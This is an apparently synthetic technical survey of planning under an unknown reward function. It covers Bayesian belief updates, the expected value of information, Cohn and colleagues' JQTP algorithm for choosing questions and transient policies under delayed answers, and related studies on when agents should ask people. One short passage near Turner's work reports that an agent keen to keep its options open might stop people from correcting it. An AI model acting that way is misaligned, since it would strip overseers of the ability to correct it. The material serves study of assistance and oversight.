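# Acting under an unknown reward function: partially observable, Bayesian and query-planning formulations

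## Acting with an uncertain reward function

An artificial agent that works for a person needs some account of what that person wants. Researchers in decision theory and machine learning usually express this as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each action in each state of the world. People can rarely write out such a rule in full, so the agent often has to act without knowing which of several candidate reward functions is correct. Cohn (2016), in *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, gives the example of a web assistant that recommends housing in Boston. Its user cares about price, distance to public transport and the safety of the neighbourhood, but the assistant does not know how she trades these off. It can recommend a flat based on its best guess, or ask her a question first.

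In a common Bayesian approach, the agent keeps a probability distribution over the candidate reward functions, called its belief, and revises it as evidence comes in. The remaining problems are how to act well on a given belief and how much it is worth to improve the belief before acting.

### Markov decision processes, with and without a hidden state

The usual model of acting step by step is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an online shop. The state is what the shop knows about a customer, including the cart's contents and the customer's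 willingness to keep shopping. An action is a product suggestion. The customer then adds something to the cart, keeps browsing or checks out, each with some probability, and the reward is the profit at checkout.

A policy, written π, picks an action for every state, such as suggesting a case to anyone with a phone in the cart. The value of a policy is the average total reward from a given starting state, with later rewards discounted. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a profit of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1, and a policy that earns that profit with probability 0.3, and otherwise nothing, has a value of 2.43. The optimal policy has the highest value from every state. When the transitions and rewards are known, standard algorithms can find it. For example, value iteration starts with a guess at the value of each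 state and repeatedly replaces it with the highest sum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward and the expected discounted value of the next state.

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state and must act on observations that give only partial information about it. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied techniques from operations research to such problems. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* describes a classic example in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a large reward is behind the other. The agent can listen for a small penalty, and it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. If it starts at even odds and hears the tiger on the left, its belief that the tiger is there rises to 0.85. A second growl from the left raises it to about 0.97.

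The agent cannot see the state, but it can always compute its own belief about the state. As Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain, a POMDP is therefore equivalent to an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs, although rewriting it this way makes it no easier to solve.

An unknown reward function fits this model as a hidden part of the state that no action can alter, with questions as actions and answers as observations. In principle, a general POMDP solver could handle the problem. Cohn argues that this becomes infeasible beyond a small number of possible questions, because the running time of such solvers often grows exponentially with the number of possible observations. A general solver also does not exploit the fact that the hidden part of the state never changes, which is the problem's most helpful feature.

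### Updating a belief about rewards

Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions, and its reward function is either R1 or R2, each with probability 0.5. Actions A and B are gambles on which function is correct, and C is safe.

| Action | Reward under R1 | Reward under R2 | Average at 0.5 / 0.5 | Average at 0.8 / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 | 0 | 6 |
| B | −10 | 10 | 0 | −6 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

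Before it acts, the agent hears from a source that names the true reward function correctly 80% of the time, whichever function that is. These probabilities make up the response model, the assumed probability P(o | R) of each answer o under each candidate R. Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

b′(R) = P(o | R) b(R) / Σ_R′ P(o | R′) b(R′)

If the answer is "R1", the new probability of R1 is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

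The evidence can also be less direct than a statement about the reward function, such as an expert's actions. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir derive the update for an agent that observes these actions. They assume that the expert in state s chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(α Q(s, a, R)), where Q(s, a, R) is the value of taking a and then acting optimally under R. The parameter α represents how much the agent trusts the expert to choose well. At α = 0, the expert's choices are random and carry no information about R.

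If α = 0.1 in the three-action problem, an expert would pick A about 65% of the time under R1 and 9% of the time under R2, so seeing the expert pick A once raises the probability of R1 from 0.5 to 0.88. Seeing the expert pick C doesn't change the belief, because C is equally likely under both functions. In 2011 Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, applied the same formula to an operator's answers when the agent asks which action she would take in some state.

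Whatever the evidence, the posterior belief equals the prior on average. The agent expects answer o with probability P(o) = Σ_R P(o | R) b(R). If b_o stands for the belief after answer o, then

Σ_o P(o) b_o(R) = Σ_o P(o | R) b(R) = b(R)

because the probabilities of the possible answers under any one R add up to 1. An uneven prior shows this better than an even one. If R1 starts at 0.7, the 80% source says "R1" with probability 0.62 and lifts the belief to about 0.90, or says "R2" with probability 0.38 and lowers it to about 0.37. The weighted average of the two is 0.7 again. An agent that could predict which way the evidence would push it, on average, should have moved its belief already.

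### Planning for the average reward

Now suppose that no more information will ever arrive. Nobody answers questions, and the agent does not even see the rewards that it earns. The best it can do is then surprisingly simple. It forms the mean reward,

m(s, a) = Σ_R b(R) R(s, a)

and plans as though m were the true reward function. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the optimal policy for m has the highest expected value under the belief, provided that the agent knows the transition function.

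The proof rests on the fact that the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards. Choose a policy π and a starting state, and let w(s, a) be the discounted number of times that π is expected to take action a in state s, so that a visit at step t counts γ^t. The value of π under reward function R is

V(π, R) = Σ_s,a w(s, a) R(s, a)

The weights w depend on the policy and on the transitions. They do not depend on R. Averaging over the belief therefore passes straight through them:

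Σ_R b(R) V(π, R) = Σ_s,a w(s, a) Σ_R b(R) R(s, a) = Σ_s,a w(s, a) m(s, a) = V(π, m)

So each policy's expected value under the belief equals its value in a single ordinary MDP with reward m, and an optimal policy for that MDP is also optimal under the belief.

In the three-action problem, the mean rewards of A, B and C under the agent's belief are 0, 0 and 1, so the agent should choose C, even though C is not optimal under either candidate reward function. An agent that knew the true reward function would choose A or B and earn 10, which is 9 more than C earns.

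This saves a lot of computation. Cohn, Durfee and Singh noted in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty* (2012) that planning with uncertain rewards and a fixed belief is no harder than solving an ordinary MDP if the agent can compute the mean reward efficiently.

Programmers often describe a reward function by a few parameters, but an agent can't always average the parameters instead of the functions. Cohn and colleagues point out that this works only if the function built from the average parameters equals the average of the functions. That holds when the reward is linear in the parameters and can fail otherwise. Suppose a person wants a robot to wait at one end of a corridor, at position 0 or position 10 with equal probability. The average position is 5, and a reward function with its goal there sends the robot to the middle, where neither candidate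 function gives any reward. The mean of the two reward functions correctly gives half the reward at each end.

The shortcut also does not carry over to unknown transitions in general. For example, a machine might earn 1 per step for as long as it runs, with γ = 0.9. If it is equally likely to be a type that never breaks, worth 10, or a type that always breaks after its first step, worth 1, its expected value is 5.5. Averaging the transitions instead gives a machine that breaks with probability 0.5 at every step, which is worth only about 1.8. Cohn notes that when beliefs about separate transitions are independent, averaging the transitions is exact if the agent can never return to a state, and only an approximation otherwise.

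### Why the result fails once the agent can learn

A two-step version of the three-action problem, with no discounting, adds a fourth action, Ask. Ask gives zero reward under either reward function and returns the answer that is correct with 80% probability. Its mean reward is 0, compared with 1 for C, so a planner that maximises the mean reward will choose C twice, for a total of 2. An agent that asks first and then follows the answer gets 0 on the first step and an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on the second.

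The proof fails because the weights now differ across reward functions. They differ because the answer depends on the true function and the next action depends on the answer. On the second step, the agent takes A with probability 0.8 if R1 is true and 0.2 if R2 is true, and the reverse for B. Averaged over the belief, it takes each action half the time, which would earn 0 at the mean reward. The expected reward of 6 comes entirely from the correlation between the agent's action and the true reward function, and averaging the rewards first discards that correlation. A contributes 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 3, and B contributes the same.

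A learning agent's policy must therefore depend on its belief as well as on the state. Cohn and colleagues track the belief as a "knowledge state" in a separate process, where questions and answers drive the transitions, while a Bayes-adaptive MDP makes the belief part of the state of a single larger process. The mean-reward result still applies in both models after the last piece of information arrives, because the belief is then fixed and the agent can plan for the mean reward under it.

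### The expected value of information

Let U(b) be the expected value of the best policy for an agent that must act on belief b from now on without learning anything more. By the mean-reward result, U(b) is the optimal value of an ordinary MDP. The expected value of information (EVOI) of a query q is the amount by which the agent expects the answer to raise this value, before any charge for asking:

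EVOI(q) = Σ_o P(o) U(b_o) − U(b)

In the three-action problem, the agent's best action before asking is C, which gives U = 1. Its best action is A after the answer "R1" and B after "R2", each with a mean reward of 6, so the EVOI is 6 − 1 = 5. If asking reduces the reward by 3, the agent still gains 2 on average by asking. If asking reduces it by more than 5, the agent should take C without asking.

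EVOI is never negative, and Jensen's inequality shows why. Each policy has an expected value that is a straight line (or a flat plane, with more candidates) as a function of the belief. U is the upper edge of all these lines, and an upper edge of straight lines is convex, which means that it bends only upwards. Jensen's inequality holds that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average:

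Σ_o P(o) U(b_o) ≥ U(Σ_o P(o) b_o) = U(b)

The last step uses the earlier fact that the posteriors average to the prior. Cohn also argues this without using convexity. After any answer, the agent can still follow its old plan, whose expected value is unchanged on average, and it switches only when the new belief makes another plan better.

If p is the probability of R1, then U is 20p − 10 for A, 10 − 20p for B, and 1 for C. The highest of the three is 1 when p is between 0.45 and 0.55, and it rises to 10 as p approaches 0 or 1. For an agent that starts at p = 0.5, an answer has value only if it can move p outside that range. A source that is right 55% of the time moves p only to 0.55 or 0.45, where the agent still can't do better than C, so the EVOI is exactly 0 even though the agent has learned something. A perfectly reliable source has an EVOI of 9, because it raises the agent's expected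 utility from 1 to 10.

EVOI is an expectation under the agent's own assumptions, so its guarantee holds only if those assumptions are correct. An agent that believes the source is right 80% of the time will compute an EVOI of 5 and follow the answer, however reliable the source really is. If the source is right only half the time, the agent averages 0, whereas C would have yielded 1. If the source is right 40% of the time, the average falls to −2. A wrong response model can therefore make a question harmful, and the agent can't detect this from the EVOI calculation.

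The definition also assumes that the agent will never ask again. Planning on that assumption is called myopic, and it can undervalue a question. One answer from the 55% source is worth nothing, but two independent answers together are worth about 0.5. They agree about half the time, and agreement moves the belief to 0.6, where the matching gamble has an expected reward of almost 2. A myopic agent evaluates the answers one at a time, finds no gain in the first, and so never gets to the second.

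Computing EVOI for a query with k possible answers requires solving k planning problems, one for each posterior, plus one for the prior. This is trivial in a three-action problem, but Cohn identifies it as the main computational obstacle in large MDPs with many possible queries.

### Where the information comes from

The definition of EVOI covers any evidence whose probability differs between the candidate reward functions, not only answers. The main formulations of the problem differ in which kinds of evidence they allow and in what the agent gives up to get it.

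The agent may see the rewards it collects. If it faces the three-action problem many times, trying A once yields a reward of 10 or −10, which reveals the true reward function. In that round, it misses the reward of 1 that it would have received from C. C gives the same reward under both functions, so an agent that always chooses C never learns which one is true.

In other settings, the agent observes the reward only if it pays a fee, as when someone has to inspect a finished piece of work to tell how good it is. The agent then decides separately whether to take an action and whether to find out its reward, and it may sensibly take the action without finding out.

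An agent can learn about the reward function by asking questions, without trying any actions, but questions take up a person's attention and often time. In the setting of Cohn and colleagues, the human operator may be busy with other tasks, so the agent must also decide what to do while it waits for an answer.

Finally, the agent may learn from another person's behaviour. If that person knows the reward function and acts on it, each of their choices is evidence about it, and they don't have to answer any questions. How much the agent can conclude from those choices depends on its model of how people choose, including the value it gives to α.

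## Planning questions over knowledge states: a machine configuration task

Cohn and colleagues designed their 2012 formulation for a robot that works for a human operator. The robot usually manages without help but occasionally needs to ask the operator what she wants. She answers truthfully but not immediately, because she may have to finish other work first, then understand the question and think about it. The communication channel can add further delay.

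The robot's behaviour between asking a question and receiving the answer is its transient policy. If it carries on working, it may make the choice it asked about before the answer arrives, but if it stops, it loses time. It therefore has to plan the question and the transient policy together.

### Two separate processes

The formulation models the robot's task and its knowledge of the operator's preferences as two separate processes. The task is an MDP with known transitions and a reward function that expresses which policies the operator prefers. The robot never observes rewards, so it learns nothing about her preferences by acting in the task. It represents what it knows about them as a belief b over a finite list of candidate reward functions.

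The second process, which Cohn and colleagues call the reward-knowledge process, tracks this belief. Its state consists of the belief, or knowledge state, and the number of steps since the last question. Its actions are queries. A query q has a cost c(q), which is a negative number or zero, and two probability distributions:

- F_q(τ) is the probability that the answer arrives τ steps after the robot asks. No answer takes longer than τ_max steps.
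- H_q(b′ | b) is the probability that the answer moves the belief from b to b′.

H_q follows from the response model by Bayes' rule. In the three-action problem, for example, A and B each earn 10 or −10 depending on the true reward function, and C always earns 1. If the robot starts at even odds and asks the source that is right 80% of the time, H_q gives probability 0.5 to each of the beliefs 0.8 / 0.2 and 0.2 / 0.8. The planner needs only F_q and H_q, whether the robot asks for the reward of an action or for the best action in some state.

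The robot can have only one open question at a time, and its belief stays the same until the answer arrives. A single transition can last several time steps, so the process is semi-Markov.

For any fixed choice of policies, neither process affects the other's transitions. Asking a question does not change the robot's physical state, and nothing the robot does changes the operator's answer or its timing. This assumption fails in some ordinary situations, such as when the robot can see its rewards, because its actions then change its belief, or when the operator answers faster if the robot is next to her, because the delay then depends on where the robot goes.

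The two processes still interact in the robot's planning. The knowledge state determines the mean reward, which the robot should maximise for as long as its belief stays fixed. The value of an answer depends on the state in which the robot receives it. The best action therefore depends on which question is awaiting an answer, and the robot should choose each question based on the state it is likely to be in when the answer arrives.

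### The value of a question and a transient policy

Suppose the robot is in state s with belief b. It asks q and follows a transient policy π until the answer arrives. This policy can depend on the time since the question as well as on the state. The robot then acts optimally on its new belief and asks nothing more. Let m_b be the mean reward under b, and let U(b, s) be the value of the best policy from state s if the belief stays at b. The expected value of the whole plan is

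Q_b(s, q, π) = c(q) + r_q(s, π) + Σ_s′ T_q(s′ | s, π) Σ_b′ H_q(b′ | b) U(b′, s′)

The first term is the cost of asking. The second is the expected reward while the robot waits:

r_q(s, π) = Σ_τ F_q(τ) E[ Σ_k γ^k m_b(s_k, a_k) ], with k running from 0 to τ − 1

This term uses the mean reward under the old belief, because the robot can't act on an answer that it has not received.

The third term is the value after the answer. It averages U over the beliefs that the answer may produce and over the states in which the robot may be by then. The weights are

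T_q(s′ | s, π) = Σ_τ F_q(τ) γ^τ P(s′ | s, π, τ)

where P(s′ | s, π, τ) is the probability that the robot is in s′ after τ steps. Because the weights include the discount, they add up to less than 1. With γ = 0.9 and a delay of exactly two steps, they add up to 0.81, so the delay reduces the value of everything after the answer by 19%.

A small example shows how much the transient policy matters. A robot assembles a machine from two parts, fitting one per step. It must choose A, B or C for the first part, with the same rewards and even odds as in the three-action problem. The second part has only one option, worth 0.5. If the robot can't ask, it should fit C first and then the second part, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45. The reverse order gives 1.4.

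Now the robot can ask the 80% source a free question, and the answer takes one step to arrive. Asking doesn't use up a step of work because it happens in the other process.

| What the robot does while it waits | Reward while waiting | Discounted value after the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits C, as it would without a question | 1 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| Nothing | 0 | 5.81 | 5.81 |
| Fits the second part | 0.5 | 5.4 | 5.9 |

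The question has no value if the robot keeps to its original plan, because it will have already fitted the first part when the answer arrives. Reversing the order of the work adds a penalty of only 0.05 and makes the question worth asking. A planner that chose the question for a fixed plan of work would never find this option.

### The JQTP algorithm

Cohn and colleagues' algorithm for finding the best combination is called JQTP, for Joint Query and Transient Policy. From the current state s and belief b, it works as follows:

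1. For each query, list the possible answers. Use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each answer and the belief that follows it.
2. For each of these new beliefs, compute the mean reward and solve the resulting MDP. This gives U(b′, s′) for every state s′ in which the robot could receive the answer.
3. Average over the answers to get G_q(s′) = Σ_b′ H_q(b′ | b) U(b′, s′), the value of being in state s′ when the answer to q arrives.
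4. Treat G_q as a final payment and find the best transient policy by working backwards from it. If the answer always takes d steps, start with W_0 = G_q and compute W_k(s) = max_a [ m_b(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) W_{k−1}(s′) ] for k = 1 to d.
5. Add c(q) to the result, and choose the query with the highest total together with its transient policy.

If the delay is random, the fourth step must also account for the probability that the answer arrives at each moment, given that it has not arrived yet. When the answer arrives, the robot updates its belief and runs the algorithm again.

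Most of the computation is in the second step. It grows linearly with the number of states the robot can reach before the answer arrives and with the number of possible new beliefs across all queries. A robot with 100 possible questions and five answers to each would have to solve 500 MDPs before asking anything.

JQTP is myopic because its plans never allow for further questions, although the robot does ask them in practice. It misses weak questions that are only useful together, and it ignores that a slow question blocks all others until the answer comes. While the robot waits for an answer about one part of the machine, it may also fit another part that it would have asked about next. Cohn and colleagues do not prove a limit on how much value the robot can lose through these errors.

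### The machine configuration experiment

Cohn and colleagues tested JQTP on a simulated agent that builds a machine for a user. The machine has three components, and each can be one of three types. The agent needs one step to select a component and another to assign its type, so the whole job takes at least six steps. It can't change a type after assigning it. The agent receives a reward of −0.2 for every step until it hands over the machine, and the discount factor is 0.9.

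The user's reward for the machine is the sum of her rewards for the three chosen types. In each of 180 trials, the experimenters drew ten candidate sets of rewards, each reward uniformly between 0 and 3. The agent considered all ten sets equally likely. At the start, it could ask the user one question, without penalty, about which type she would choose for a given component. Her answer was always correct and always took two steps.

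| Algorithm | Question | Behaviour while waiting | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| JQTP | Chosen jointly with the behaviour | Chosen jointly with the question | Highest |
| JQTP with clustering | As JQTP, with similar beliefs grouped | As JQTP, with similar beliefs grouped | Close to JQTP with 20 or more groups |
| Best query for the prior policy | Best one for a fixed plan | Follows the plan it would use without asking | Below JQTP |
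| Prior policy | None | Follows the same plan | Lower again |
| Best query for waiting | Best one for an agent that waits | Does nothing for two steps | Lowest |

JQTP was certain to come first, because it finds the exact optimum when the agent can ask only one question and must ask it at the start. The experiment could only show how large its lead would be. It provides no evidence about how much myopic planning reduces performance, because there were no later questions to overlook.

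Less predictably, an agent that chose the best possible question and waited for the answer did worse than one that never asked. By a rough calculation, the agent can expect a reward of about 1.7 per component without an answer, or about 5.2 for the machine. An answer raises the expected reward for the component asked about to 2.25. It also rules out some of the ten candidates, which helps a little with the other two components and brings the total to about 6. But waiting two steps for the answer discounts this total by a factor of 0.81, to about 4.9, and adds two more step penalties.

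JQTP avoids this loss because two steps are exactly enough to select and assign one component. The agent asks about a component it is less sure about and configures one it is fairly sure about while it waits for the answer. The agent with the fixed plan also works during the delay, but it configures the components in a set order. It sometimes has to skip the most useful question because it will already have configured that component when the answer arrives.

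Waiting can be a good policy in other tasks. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) analyses a choice between two rewards, one of which the decision-maker must estimate from a series of noisy observations. Delaying the choice is often optimal, particularly if the two rewards are hard to tell apart at first and further observations carry little penalty. That decision-maker keeps learning while it waits, whereas the agent in the machine task gets one answer after two steps and has other useful work to do until then.

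### Grouping similar beliefs

Cohn and colleagues group beliefs with similar mean rewards so that JQTP has fewer MDPs to solve. They cluster the beliefs with K-means, measuring the distance between two beliefs as the sum of the absolute differences between their mean rewards. JQTP solves one MDP for the centre of each cluster and uses the resulting values for every belief in that cluster.

In the machine task, clustering the 382 possible beliefs into 20 groups came close to the full performance of JQTP in about 30% of the computation time. However, only 10 of the beliefs were distinct, nine for the three possible answers about each of three components and one for the case in which the belief does not change. Checking for duplicates would therefore have saved even more computation without any approximation. Performance fell gradually when the algorithm had to merge distinct beliefs, but the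 task had few of these.

The theoretical argument for clustering starts with two reward functions that differ by at most ε for every state and action. The values of any fixed policy under them can then differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε / (1 − γ). The same limit applies to their optimal values, because the best policy for one function loses at most this much under the other. By applying this to the mean rewards of two beliefs b1 and b2, we get

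max_s | U(b1, s) − U(b2, s) | ≤ max_s,a | m_b1(s, a) − m_b2(s, a) | / (1 − γ)

JQTP needs this bound, but Theorem 2 in the 2012 paper is different. Its left-hand side is the difference between two averages of optimal values, Σ_R b1(R) V*_R(s) and Σ_R b2(R) V*_R(s), where V*_R(s) is the optimal value from state s if R is known to be the true reward function. The first line of the proof replaces each average with the optimal value for the mean reward. An average of optimal values does not in general equal the optimal value for the mean reward, and the theorem is false as printed.

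We can get a counterexample by adding a third candidate, R3, to the three-action problem. R3 gives 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. We then compare an agent that considers R1 and R2 equally likely with one that is certain of R3.

| | R1 or R2, at even odds | Certain of R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward of A, B and C | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Average of the optimal values | 10 | 1 |
| Value of the best action on this belief | 1 | 1 |
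| EVOI of the source that is right 80% of the time | 5 | 0 |
| EVOI of a perfectly reliable source | 9 | 0 |

The mean rewards are identical, so the printed theorem implies that the average optimal values are too, but they are 10 and 1. The first agent doesn't know which function is true, so it chooses C and earns 1, as the second does. The corrected bound holds here with a difference of zero. The mistake does not affect the algorithm, because JQTP uses U in its calculations.

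The last two rows of the table show a more important limitation. Both agents should do the same thing now, but a question could be very valuable to the first and is useless to the second. An answer has value only if the candidates disagree, and the mean reward does not record how much they disagree. A myopic planner can safely merge the two beliefs because it assumes that no more questions will follow. A planner that looked further ahead would have to compare the beliefs themselves.

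Even the corrected bound can be loose. If γ = 0.9 and two mean rewards differ by at most 0.1, the bound allows their values to differ by 1, which is large compared with the experiment's average values of between 1.2 and 2.4. The bound covers the case where the rewards differ at every step forever. In the machine task, the agent receives the uncertain reward only once, so the actual difference in value could not exceed 0.1.

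### When the answer reveals the whole reward function

The average of the optimal values is the right quantity for an agent that is about to learn the true reward function. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, studies an assistant that receives the complete function at a random time and has no evidence about it before then. He proves that the assistant's expected value is the mean reward it collects before receiving the function, plus the discounted average of the optimal values from the state it is in when it receives the function. This matches the formula of Cohn and colleagues for a free question with a perfectly informative answer.

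Turner also shows that the problem becomes simpler if the assistant has the same probability p of learning the reward function at every step. The best transient policy no longer depends on how long the assistant has waited. It is the optimal policy of an ordinary MDP with discount factor (1 − p)γ and reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) m(s) + p Σ_R b(R) V*_R(s)

If p is close to zero, the assistant should maximise the mean reward. If p is larger, it should give up some of that reward to stay in states from which it can do well under many candidates.

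Turner tested this idea in two small gridworlds by revealing the true reward function after ten steps. One agent maximised the reward it was given at the start, while a more cautious agent was also penalised for changing its ability to pursue randomly chosen goals. In the first gridworld, where an agent could push a crate into a corner and never get it out again, the cautious agent scored higher on 780 of 1,000 random reward functions. In the second, where the agent could bump into a person, it scored higher on only 493, so caution made little difference in most cases.

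Turner notes that an agent with an incentive to keep its options open might also stop people from correcting it. His model can't represent this, because the assistant receives the reward function no matter what it does. Cohn and colleagues similarly assume that the agent's actions can't stop the operator from answering.

### Asking in the middle of a task

Much of the later work on asking questions during a task assumes no delay between question and answer. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) trained a robot on many tasks in advance, so that it had a value function for each candidate reward function. During a new task, the robot could ask a person which of two actions she preferred and get an immediate answer. At each step, it computed the expected value of information (EVOI) of the possible questions and asked the one with the highest EVOI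 if that value was above a fixed threshold.

To avoid replanning for every new belief, the robot averages an action's values under the candidate reward functions. This average is too optimistic because each value is calculated as if the robot will know the true reward function from the next step on. In a two-step version of the three-action problem with no discounting, the average includes a reward of 10 on the second step, although a robot that learns nothing will earn only 1. The EVOI calculation is also myopic, which makes it too pessimistic. Myers and colleagues suggest, without proof, that the two errors may partly cancel out, since the robot is most overconfident about situations in which it would probably ask again.

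Their printed formula for EVOI contains a mistake similar to the one in Theorem 2. It takes the value of the best action under each candidate and then averages over the belief. Since the beliefs after the possible answers average to the belief before the question, the formula gives zero for every question (10 − 10 in the three-action problem). According to the accompanying text, EVOI is the gain in the expected value of the action the robot actually takes. Computing that requires averaging over the belief before choosing the action, which gives 5 for the 80% source. The robots in the experiments did ask questions, so the code presumably does this.

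In a driving-simulator study with 22 people, the method asked 8.2 questions on average, compared with 10.3 for a method that asked when it was most uncertain and 8.8 for one that asked at random. The car's average speed differed from what people wanted by 7.9%, compared with 14.7% for the uncertainty-based method and 11.3% for the random one. Participants also agreed more strongly that the car asked at important moments, rating it 5.3 out of 7 on average, against 4.0 for the uncertainty-based method. On the other four survey questions, its lead over that method was not statistically significant.

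Myers and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be able to answer immediately in fast traffic. They suggest that a robot could predict several steps ahead which questions will be valuable and ask them early. That would bring back the problem of what to do while waiting.

*Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extends one-step planning to a whole sequence of tasks. The robot can do a task itself, hand it to a person, ask to be taught a skill, or ask how the person wants the task done. To decide whether to ask about a preference, it replans all the remaining tasks under each possible answer. It asks only if the average cost of these plans, plus the cost of the question, is no higher than the cost of its current plan. JQTP makes the same comparison, apart from the immediate answer.

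They compared their planner with a method that asks about preferences whenever its confidence is low. In a simulated delivery task with a moderate teaching cost, their planner asked 4.1 preference questions per run instead of 6.9 and reduced the total cost from 893 to 840. On a real conveyor belt with 20 objects, it asked 1.5 questions on average instead of 14, although this comparison covers only four runs. The other method wasted questions on objects that it then handed to the person anyway. When the teaching cost was low, the total cost did not differ. The planner also has to know the full list of tasks in advance, which may not be realistic.

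Other systems still use uncertainty to decide when to ask, without checking whether the answer could change their next action. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) asks when its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds a scaled cost of interruption. If every plausible goal requires the same next step, the robot may interrupt the person for an answer it can't use yet.

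### Late answers and busy people

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses value when it arrives late. They removed one piece of information from a language-model agent's instructions and supplied it partway through the task, at a point set as a percentage of the number of actions a fully informed agent needs. The table gives the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeded on a set of tool-use tasks.

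| Missing information | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| The data to use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

Gulati and colleagues attribute the decline to the share of completed actions that depend on the missing information, since the agent can't undo those actions. In Cohn and colleagues' formulation, this corresponds to the state in which the answer arrives. They say information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the 10% mark, but at 30% it still provided about a quarter of the original gain.

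When agents learned which data to use only at the 90% mark, they did worse than when they never found out. EVOI is never negative, so an agent that plans correctly can't do worse on average because it received information. The agents may have disrupted sound work in response to the late message, but some of these averages come from few tasks, so the difference could be noise.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) also study delayed answers in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* Their agent needs a piece of information to finish its task. In each period, it can search existing records for the information or continue with work that does not depend on it. It can also send a question to a person, who is available in each period with a fixed probability. While it waits for an answer, the agent can keep working or searching, and it can withdraw the question if a search succeeds.

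An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask a person sooner than an agent without any. Suppose the person is available half the time, and one search is enough to establish whether the records contain the information, which they do with probability 0.5. A search costs 0.1, while each period of delay, each question sent and each answer costs 1. If the agent has no other work, it should search first, at an expected cost of 3.1, because asking first costs 3.3. With one period of other work left, it should ask first, because that costs 3.55 and searching first costs 3.6. The agent can do the other work while the person answers, whereas a search would take time away from that work. Asking first raises the probability that the person has to answer from 0.5 to 0.75.

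Wang and colleagues also consider several agents that share one person, a problem that Cohn and colleagues left for future work in 2012. The person cannot always choose optimally by giving each question a fixed priority score. In one example, agent A has an urgent task and a 75% chance of finding its information in the records, while agent B has a less urgent task and a 10% chance. The person should answer A first if only these two need help, but B first if a third agent joins that has no chance of finding its information. A can search the records while the person answers B, and if A succeeds, the person is free to help the third agent.

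Finding the exact optimum becomes too slow as the number of tasks grows. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate how much the tasks in each pair delay each other and add up these delays to choose what to do next. In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, the resulting policy's cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum, compared with 31% for a policy that always asks and never searches. Mistaken estimates of how often the person is available, or of how likely a search is to succeed, raised the cost for some groups by up to 10%.

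Wang and colleagues' agents can't finish a task on a best guess, whereas Cohn and colleagues' robot can plan for the mean reward when an answer is slow to arrive. Wang and colleagues suggest letting agents act on a best guess in future work, at the risk of having to redo the task if the guess was wrong.

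## Choosing a question by its value, by uncertainty or by worst-case regret

If answers arrive immediately and the agent acts only after its last question, it does not have to plan what to do while it waits, but it still has to decide which question to ask and when to stop. Much of the research on this problem comes from decision support, where a system interviews a person before recommending a single decision. Researchers in this field usually use the term "utility function" for the function that assigns a number to each final outcome, and it serves as the reward function.

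### Interviewing a patient before one decision

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, studied prenatal testing for conditions such as Down's syndrome. A pregnant woman can have chorionic villus sampling, amniocentesis or no test, and then decide whether to end the pregnancy. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling raises it more, but it is more accurate and can be done earlier. Clinicians often applied one utility function to every patient, which led them to recommend testing to all women over 35. Chajewska and colleagues found that the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

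The usual way to measure such preferences is the standard gamble. The interviewer asks whether the person would prefer a given outcome for sure or a gamble that gives the best possible outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, so a person who prefers the sure outcome gives it a utility of at least p. A conventional interviewer varies p until the person is indifferent, then moves on to the next outcome. The prenatal model has 108 outcomes, so a complete interview would be exhausting.

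Chajewska and colleagues' system starts from a belief about the woman's utilities, estimated from earlier patients. At each step, it asks the gamble question with the highest EVOI, which may be about a different outcome from the last one, and updates the belief. It stops when the expected loss from making a recommendation now falls below a threshold. This loss is the average difference in value between the best decision for the woman's true utility function and the recommended one. It equals the EVOI of a perfectly reliable source. In the three-action problem, where A and B each earn 10 or −10 depending on the true reward function and C always earns 1, this is 9.

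Although p can take infinitely many values, the system has to check only a few. Each plan's expected value is a straight-line function of one outcome's utility, and the best p lies where two of these lines cross. For example, suppose a person can have either an outcome whose utility u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, or an alternative worth 0.3.

| Question | Information in the answer | Expected value of the decision | EVOI |
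|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | – |
| Is u at least 0.5? | 1 bit | 0.525 | 0.025 |
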